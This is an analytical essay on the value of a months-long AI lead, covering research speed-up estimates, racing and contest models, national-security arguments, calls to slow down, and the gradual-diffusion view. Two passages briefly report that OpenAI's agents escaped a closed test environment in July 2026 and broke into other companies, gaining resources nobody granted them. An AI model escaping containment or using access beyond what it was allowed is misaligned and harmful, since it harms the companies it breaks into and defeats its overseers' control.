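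The agents' performance also varies by task. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and they did well at checking on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for use and coding.

Cotra worked in the other direction, starting from METR's estimate that capability is growing twice as fast and asking how much faster researchers must be working. Capability growth is the sum of growth from better methods and growth from more computing power. If methods used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

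The next step allows for the computing that experiments need. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, then:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models.

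The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the result depends heavily on labour's share. If that share were one third instead of one half, researchers would have to be 8 to 27 times as fast, while at two thirds they would have to be only about 3 to 5 times as fast. And if AI didn't cause the doubling, we can't use the calculation to infer anything about researchers' speed.

A doubled pace of research is hard to maintain. New ideas get harder to find sooner when research moves faster, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for that. AI must therefore give researchers more and more help just to keep them at twice the old pace. That is possible, since the models are still improving, but the pace would fall back if a few releases in a row brought little improvement.

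### Mathematics as a preview

Patel thinks AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September 2026. The next month OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. Patel expects a similar avalanche of results in AI research, where many valuable problems are also well defined. Pachocki has written that such results could conceivably extend to pretraining as soon as 2027.

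In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". On this view, AI has automated proof, which is only part of mathematics. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real aim, human understanding, which AI does not achieve by producing proofs nobody understands.

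Patel draws the opposite conclusion. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or start new fields, so a great deal must be possible without those abilities, especially in AI research, where results matter more than theory.

Two of Anthropic's experiments suggest that AI can speed up some AI research. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also gave AI agents a safety research problem, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

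But people had chosen the safety problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Ord's objection applies here too. Deciding what to measure is part of AI research, and models did badly at it when METR asked them to design tests.

Checking is also much slower in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but testing a training method at full scale requires training a full-sized model. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes search could have finished nearly thirty times in that period. Most experiments are far smaller, though, and AI could make rapid progress on those.

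### Rivals without the same models

Rivals can't use Anthropic's unreleased models, but some of these seem only slightly better than public ones. dprkay noticed that two internal models in METR's data scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At the current trend of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. Other internal models may be much further ahead.

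A rival that buys agents from a leading lab also pays more for them than the lab does, because the price includes the lab's profit margin. If OpenAI's margin resembles the 44% that PitchBook inferred for Anthropic, agents that a rival buys for $7,000 cost OpenAI about $3,900 to run.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have strong internal models, but so far neither has gained a lasting lead by accelerating first. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024, overtook the others, and led until Anthropic sped up too and caught up.

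The outcome would be different if one lab stayed faster. If Anthropic kept its pace of 1.9 and a rival managed only 1.4, the rival would make about 74% as much progress as Anthropic each month, and its lag would grow by a little over three months a year. The 1.4 is METR's figure for all developers, including Anthropic, so it is only a rough guide to a rival's pace.

Scores on the index now rise by about 29 points a year, so a rival that stays three months behind trails by seven points, up from four at the old pace.

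## What a lead is worth to a rival, a state and everyone else

A seven-point lead can be worth far more to the lab that holds it than to anyone else. Suppose two labs are about to release equally good models, and users would gain $3 billion from getting one a month early. Suppose also that customers stay with whichever model arrives first, and that their business will bring $50 billion in profit. Each lab would then pay up to $50 billion to release a month before the other, because doing so takes that profit from its rival, even though the extra month is worth only $3 billion to users.

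If hurrying also makes an accident more likely, the public may be worse off. But the public can also gain more from an advance than its developer does, as happened with the transistor.

### A contest in which everyone pays

Labs racing to build a decisive model spend their money whether they win or lose. Economists call this an all-pay contest, unlike an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays.

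Suppose two equally able labs compete for a prize worth V, and whichever spends more wins. Neither can settle on a fixed sum. If one lab were known to spend $60 billion, the other would spend $61 billion, and so on up to V, at which point one of them would do better to spend nothing. The only stable outcome is for each lab to be unpredictable, with its spending equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and V. A lab that spends *x* then wins with probability *x*/V, so:

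expected profit = V × (*x*/V) − *x* = 0

Each lab spends V/2 on average, so together they can expect to spend the whole prize. With a prize of $100 billion, they spend an average of $50 billion each and expect to make nothing. If the prize were $100 trillion, they would spend a thousand times as much and still expect to make nothing, so competing for a huge prize can be a poor investment.

The same model can be used to value a lead. Suppose one lab starts with work that would cost its rival $5 billion to match. The rival will never spend more than V, so the leader can guarantee victory by spending $5 billion less than V, which leaves it a profit of $5 billion. The leader can expect exactly that profit when both labs play as well as they can, so the head start is worth what it would cost the rival to match, however large the prize.

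Real races are less harsh because luck matters. If each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two equal labs each spend only a quarter of the prize's value and expect a profit of another quarter. With five labs, total spending rises to 80% of the prize and each lab's expected profit falls to 4%. Losing AI labs can also recover some of their spending by selling their models and reusing their chips, but competition still uses up much of the prize's value.

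### The case for every month of lead

Governments may value a lead for reasons unrelated to profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that "every month of lead" over China will matter for security and safety.

Aschenbrenner's security argument is that superintelligence would act as billions of scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night. Whoever had it first could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains as an advantage large enough to dominate the world completely. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when he thinks the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition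 lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

The safety argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time to stop and check its work. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it for that delay, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. Everyone benefits from such a lead, but only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety.

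Both arguments are about an alliance of democracies leading China, so neither is a reason to value a three-week lead for Anthropic over OpenAI. Competition between the two companies could even use up the margin that Aschenbrenner wants to preserve, since neither company can stop to check its work without the risk of falling behind the other.

### What a decisive lead would need

A lead of a few months can decide a conflict only if technology is advancing extremely fast. Suppose a decisive advantage takes a gap of 25 years, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War. The required pace depends on the length of the lead:

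| Lead | Pace of military technology needed, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 12.5 times |
| 1 year | 25 times |
| 6 months | 50 times |
| 2 months | 150 times |

Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal pace. At that speed, a lead of somewhat under two and a half years would reproduce the technological gap of the Gulf War. He says "mere months" could be decisive only if a rapid intelligence explosion occurs, and he suggests hacking as a weapon that could be used without waiting for factories.

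A September 2026 white paper by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, warned that a year of AI advances might take only weeks. If that means four weeks, the pace would be 13 times normal, and a 25-year gap would still take almost two years to open. Weapons research could be faster or slower than AI research. The white paper calls such a speedup far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

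The leader must also keep its work from being stolen. Aschenbrenner thought that security at American labs in 2024 was so poor that China could infiltrate them easily, and that somebody could explain the most important methods in a one-hour call. If he was right, the labs were spending billions on a lead they could quickly lose. The atomic bomb is a precedent, since Soviet spies helped end the American monopoly on it after only four years.

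A rival can also train a model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic believes the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it outlaws distillation and closes the gaps in its chip export rules. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 bases its case on the democracies' advantage in computing power. Aschenbrenner was less sure that this advantage would last. He estimated that Chinese chips cost only two to three times as much for the same performance, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

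Finally, the leader needs to be able to use its lead in a way that the rival can't counter, even with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and new defences to shoot down the rest. But a disarming attack has to be almost perfect. If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. No government could rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

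The rival would also have time to react. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes, including attacks on data centres before the leader has pulled away. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who want to beat China on related grounds, arguing that one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. *Please don't win the AI race* asks American readers to imagine China in front, and argues that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control.

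All three conditions have to be met, and they might be. But if each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. American officials often talk as if the matter were settled. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". AI companies helped spread this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

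### Most technologies were not races

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that most technologies are not races. Some country was first with electricity, cars and computers, but others caught up, and no country came to rule the world by being first. He sees nuclear weapons as closer to an exception. He argued that a lead of a few months in AI matters only if progress becomes so fast that a great deal happens in those months. Someone who expects AI to develop like other technologies therefore has little reason to race. If progress is fast enough for a short lead to matter, people also have to worry about whether anyone can control AI.

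A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that all three had been races. The commenter estimated that America dominated cars for 60 or 70 years from about 1900, a period that included two world wars. By the second, the American army had more trucks than horses, while the German army had more horses. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union gave up on its own computer designs and decided to copy Western ones.

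Others replied that Germany had been early in car technology and still fell behind, because the United States had a much larger economy and more oil. The Americans also didn't need a secret design to build more trucks. These cases show that a technological advantage can matter enormously in a war, but the advantages lasted for decades and depended on industrial capacity, so they are weak evidence that a three-month lead is worth a fortune.

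Even the atomic bomb did not give the United States lasting control. While it alone had the bomb, the United States neither defeated the Soviet Union nor stopped the Soviets from building one. Aschenbrenner hopes that a leader in superintelligence could impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks America did with nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet test, and the two rivals negotiated it together.

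### How a close race reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the effect of competition on safety in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down:

speed = capability − safety

The fastest team builds the AI, and the safety level that team chose is the probability that the AI works safely. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

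Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. To keep the follower from overtaking, the leader can be no more careful than:

*s* = *d* / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

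Under complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 50% if its lead is 0.5, but only 10% if its lead is 0.1. With the smaller lead, the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten, even though a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead makes the leader safer. But halving the enmity between rivals does as much good as doubling the lead, and it costs far less than a data centre. The model's results also depend heavily on how the rivals see each other. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, argues that states will rationally ignore the risk of extinction because all countries share it while only one gets the prize. This argument holds if losing the race is as bad as extinction. If losing is only half as bad, a state should let a careful rival win unless its own AI is at least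 half as likely to be safe as the rival's.

In the model, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race less safe. If two completely hostile teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and know neither capability, both choose a safety level of 50%. If they can see both, the winner's average safety level falls to 33%, because a close race forces the leader to take less care. Publishing a record of pretraining loss, as OpenAI did in November 2026, could have this effect. It could also help rivals check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, a benefit the model leaves out.

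The model assumes that any safety work slows development. But some safety work may cause little delay, or even bring enough benefit to make up for it. Mowshowitz thinks the labs invest so little in alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) that spending more would be in their own interest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated that safety advocates' concrete demands would set the United States back perhaps 1–2%, compared with a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power.

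### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

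The letter had 1,224 signatures after about a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to.

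Pachocki (2026), who works at OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, and that no lab had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was concentrating on recursive self-improvement because he believed it was the only way to remain at the frontier.

The same month, Amodei (2026) published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first step, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people: labs in democratic countries would limit the pace of progress, and then authoritarian governments would join an agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

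In November Amodei proposed legislation that would also limit the speed of AI self-improvement. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its favour.

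The charge has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic. He says the company was ahead at the time and wanted other labs to adopt tests it already used. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent if they earned a fifth as much as the employees working beside them and could apply for the same jobs. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of asking for rules in public while paying lobbyists to defeat them, and cites OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states.

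Amodei had answered similar criticism in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, including itself.

### What the calls reveal

Sincere fear and self-interest would both lead a lab to ask for a joint slowdown. In the all-pay contest for $100 billion, two labs that spend $50 billion each expect no profit. If they agreed to spend $10 billion each, each would have the same chance of winning as before and an expected profit of $40 billion. The public would gain if the slower race were safer, but could lose from higher prices and slower progress. Competition law makes such agreements difficult partly because of those harms, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

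In these calls, the labs' leaders accept reaching the next level of capability later, as long as their rivals do too, but they resist losing their position relative to those rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Amodei also presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up either commercial advantage or America's lead.

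Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being first also has non-commercial value, because a leading company can do more to make its competitors adopt good safety practices. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, rejected this defence and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

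In a post that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter test of sincerity. He said that if the lab with the best model wants to slow self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. No leading lab has done this, and one that did would give up its lead. Howard opposes a slowdown, so he is testing the labs' consistency rather than recommending a policy.

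The labs have accepted smaller setbacks. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents' break-in. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At the recent pace of about 29 index points a year, a complete halt of 14 days would set Anthropic back about one point, and one of 60 to 90 days would set it back five to seven. The actual losses are smaller because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Anthropic is accepting the 14-day delay by itself, but Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab accept the longer one.

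## The case that AI spreads like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of a lab's customers need years to make use of a new model. If they are right, a lab would lose little by waiting 60 or 90 days. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" but still expect its effects to be large. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution.

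In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly, and write that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. Evidence about what people do with AI, rather than benchmark scores, can therefore settle whether they are right.

### From invention to everyday use

The essay separates several stages that discussions of AI often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Individuals and firms then start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down:

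| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last obstacles to a working product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety concerns |
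| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption can also delay invention. Narayanan argued that models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use them. He gave self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example. If he is right, a lab's models cannot improve much faster than people adopt them. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts his view with *AI 2027*, in which a lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

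Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", because having a tool is different from using it. Hundreds of millions of people can get a new chatbot feature on the day its developer releases it, which makes AI seem to spread faster than any earlier technology. But almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan also notes in his slides that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures describe older models, and people may find today's worth more of their time.

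### Capability and reliability

A company can't safely hand over important work to a system that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Narayanan said in his keynote that a reliable AI agent should perform consistently, cope with small changes in its environment, detect whether it has succeeded, and avoid irreversible failures, such as deleting a company's database.

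Suppose two agents each process 70% of invoices correctly. One always succeeds with the same 70 of 100 kinds of invoice, while the other has a 30% chance of failing on any invoice. A company can give the first agent those 70 kinds and leave the rest to its staff, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work. Narayanan said that none of the benchmarks his team examined could distinguish the two.

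His team tested models that three leading labs had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability increased by only five or ten percentage points. At that average rate, a three-month lead would amount to about one point of reliability. A gain of that size could matter a great deal for an agent that already rarely fails, but hardly matter for one that fails often.

Narayanan concluded that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, handling high-stakes work, and running without supervision. The first lab to combine all three would have a much more valuable product than a lab that was only a few index points ahead.

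### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a more intelligent system is not necessarily more powerful, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan says that someone brought here from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although the difference comes from learning and tools, not better brains. The Ezra Klein Show titled its 2026 interview with him *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

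If they are right, what an AI system can do in the world depends heavily on what it controls, such as money, machinery, data and legal authority. A model might design an excellent drug, but somebody still has to test it, which Narayanan says often takes thousands of people and 10–15 years. A rival with a slightly worse model and permission to run the trial would be better placed than a leader without that permission.

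Narayanan and Kapoor expect extra intelligence to bring little benefit in some tasks. In their essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander disagreed in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that human evolution did not select for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had in mind a limit set by the available data, not by biology. They think skilled teams with simple software can already extract nearly all the information those data contain.

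The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but intelligence can be used to gain power. Labs with strong models have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors and used the money to buy chips. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers in July 2026, they gained access to resources that nobody had given them. The outside world's control over resources therefore slows a more capable system but doesn't necessarily stop it.

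### A short lead and slow customers

Suppose a hospital group needs two years to reorganise around something a new model can do. If a rival lab matches the model three months after its release, the rival will have had the capability for 21 months by the time the hospitals are ready. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 13-fold a year, so a job that cost $100 at the start will by then cost about 60 cents. The leading lab earns a premium only from customers who can use the model immediately. These customers matter, since a small group of heavy users already supplies most of the leading labs' business revenue, but they are a small part of the economy.

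Narayanan applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that AI's economic potential already exists and that countries will realise it through decades of work on reliability, regulation and making professional knowledge available to models, not by reaching some capability milestone first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI, not a sprint to AGI. Lawfare adds that AI products have few of the network effects that helped early social media leaders keep their position by making their products more useful as more people joined.

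On this view, a lab may gain more by helping customers than by getting slightly further ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think the labs are reluctantly reaching the same conclusion. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides.

Another RAND report describes how an early lead in AGI could last even though deployment matters. Better AI gets used more, which earns the leader money to reinvest in better AI, until followers can no longer catch up. But if customers take two years to reorganise, this loop runs slowly, and a follower three months behind has plenty of time to enter the market. The loop would favour the leader much more if customers could adopt AI within weeks.

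### Steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added only 0.01–0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830, or about 1% in total over seventy years. By his estimates, its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and in 1800 they supplied about 35,000 horsepower in Britain, compared with 120,000 from water. Steam became much more important when high-pressure engines made power cheaper.

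Electricity had a similar delay. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economist Paul David gave the classic explanation in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). As O'Reilly recounts, David was responding to Robert Solow's quip that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

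A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. Larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920 and 75% by 1929, according to Cutover, a software company. David found that the spread of motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts the delay between Edison's first power station and visible productivity gains at nearly forty years.

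A slightly better motor would have done little for a factory that still drove everything from one shaft. But two old technologies can't show how long the delay will be for AI, and later ones have tended to spread faster. Crafts found that computers contributed more to American growth in their early decades than steam had to Britain's. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies across many countries and also found that newer ones arrived with shorter delays. A forty-year delay therefore looks more like a pessimistic guess than a central one.

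Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then moves ten of the workers to redesigning its operations around a new technology. It now makes 90 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the new design is valuable. A few years later it makes 120 units with 100 workers. Measured productivity jumps by a third, but part of that jump is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. When they adjusted for such investment tied to computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

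The J-curve supports the gradual view in one respect, because firms have to make costly changes before a technology raises their productivity. It also means that weak productivity figures in the early years are poor evidence that a technology is failing.

### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

When tasks are complements, the ones that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get done, as in Amdahl's law. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links".

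Take an analyst who produces one report in an eight-hour day, spending four hours on drafting and four on discussing the work with clients. AI takes over the drafting, while the discussions still take four hours per report:

| Time needed for drafting | Reports per eight-hour day |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.00 |
| 24 minutes | 1.82 |
| 12 minutes | 1.90 |
| None | 2.00 |

Even instant drafting would only double the analyst's output. The model that drafts in 24 minutes raises output by 82%, and one that is twice as fast raises it by only another 5%. A client would have little reason to pay much more for the faster model.

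Narayanan uses similar reasoning to explain why programmers still have jobs. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly, an engineer's output would rise by only 50%.

Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a model of economic growth and fitted it to the history of US automation. In their forecast, automation speeds up growth for decades, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The size of these effects depends on how heavily the economy relies on the tasks that people still do, which could change as AI spreads.

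The same arithmetic makes improvements very valuable when a job is almost fully automated. Suppose AI does everything for the analyst except one hour of discussion per report. A better model that cuts this to half an hour would double output, from eight reports a day to sixteen. So a small lead could be worth little for years, then become very valuable if it let one lab automate the last few tasks before anyone else.

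theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. He sees no reason why it shouldn't, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing any remaining task and train a model on the recordings. This would strengthen many weak links, but a recording of a clinical trial doesn't make the next trial faster.

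People can also strengthen weak links by changing rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that analysts should start by identifying the delay in drug testing, then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. They hold a version of the gradual view, but they do not claim that the present delays are permanent.

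### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made an influential forecast in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", using a simple rule:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by about 0.66% in total over the decade. He lowered the figure to 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks would probably be harder for AI.

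The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. It took its estimate that 23% of exposed tasks were worth automating from a study of computer vision, and its cost savings from experiments with early language models. Since then, models have become much cheaper for a given level of performance and far better at paid freelance work. This suggests that firms could profitably use AI for more tasks and save more on each. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating and the saving on each doubled, the same rule would give a gain of 2.9%.

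That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure, but still far from an industrial revolution. His rule predicts growth on that scale only if AI affects most work or speeds up the discovery of new technologies. He did not expect faster discovery to matter much within ten years, which is now his most doubtful assumption, given AI's results in mathematics and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Nobody can check the ten-year total until 2034, and the productivity figures so far reflect many influences besides AI.

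### Four ways AI could spread faster

A company can often get a better language model by changing a setting in software it already uses, whereas a factory owner had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that easy access removes one delay, but say it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to change their habits and organisations their structure. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) similarly argues that society has more inertia now than in earlier technological revolutions, and thinks this one could take a century.

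"Slightly" may be an understatement. David blamed much of the delay in electrification on old factories that were still profitable, so their owners had good reason not to replace them. Most users of AI don't have to scrap anything comparable.

AI can also help people adopt it. An agent can connect a model to a company's databases, write training material for staff and suggest a better way to organise the work, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system can't remove them. Their reply is convincing for laws, liability and disputes between departments, but less so for the many firms whose main obstacle is linking old software together, since agents increasingly do that work.

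One objection is that new firms could avoid reorganisation by building themselves around AI from the start. Electrification supports this objection. David noted that fast-growing industries, which were building new factories anyway, were among the first to electrify fully. A new law firm or software company could likewise employ a few people and many AI agents, then take customers from older competitors.

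Regulation would stop some of these firms, and Kapoor and colleagues mention existing bans on legal advice from AI. If the others together held 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would still take almost six years to reach half of it. That is much less time than electrification took, but far longer than a three-month lead. If several labs sold equally useful models, these firms could also buy from whichever was cheapest.

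The most serious objection is that AI labs can immediately use a new model to write code and run experiments, without persuading customers or waiting for regulators. They avoid most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the work produces a better model.

Narayanan accepts that companies may achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, but he thinks the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its own design and a computer keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated hunt for better settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects rapid progress in speed, efficiency and other things a computer can measure, but not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

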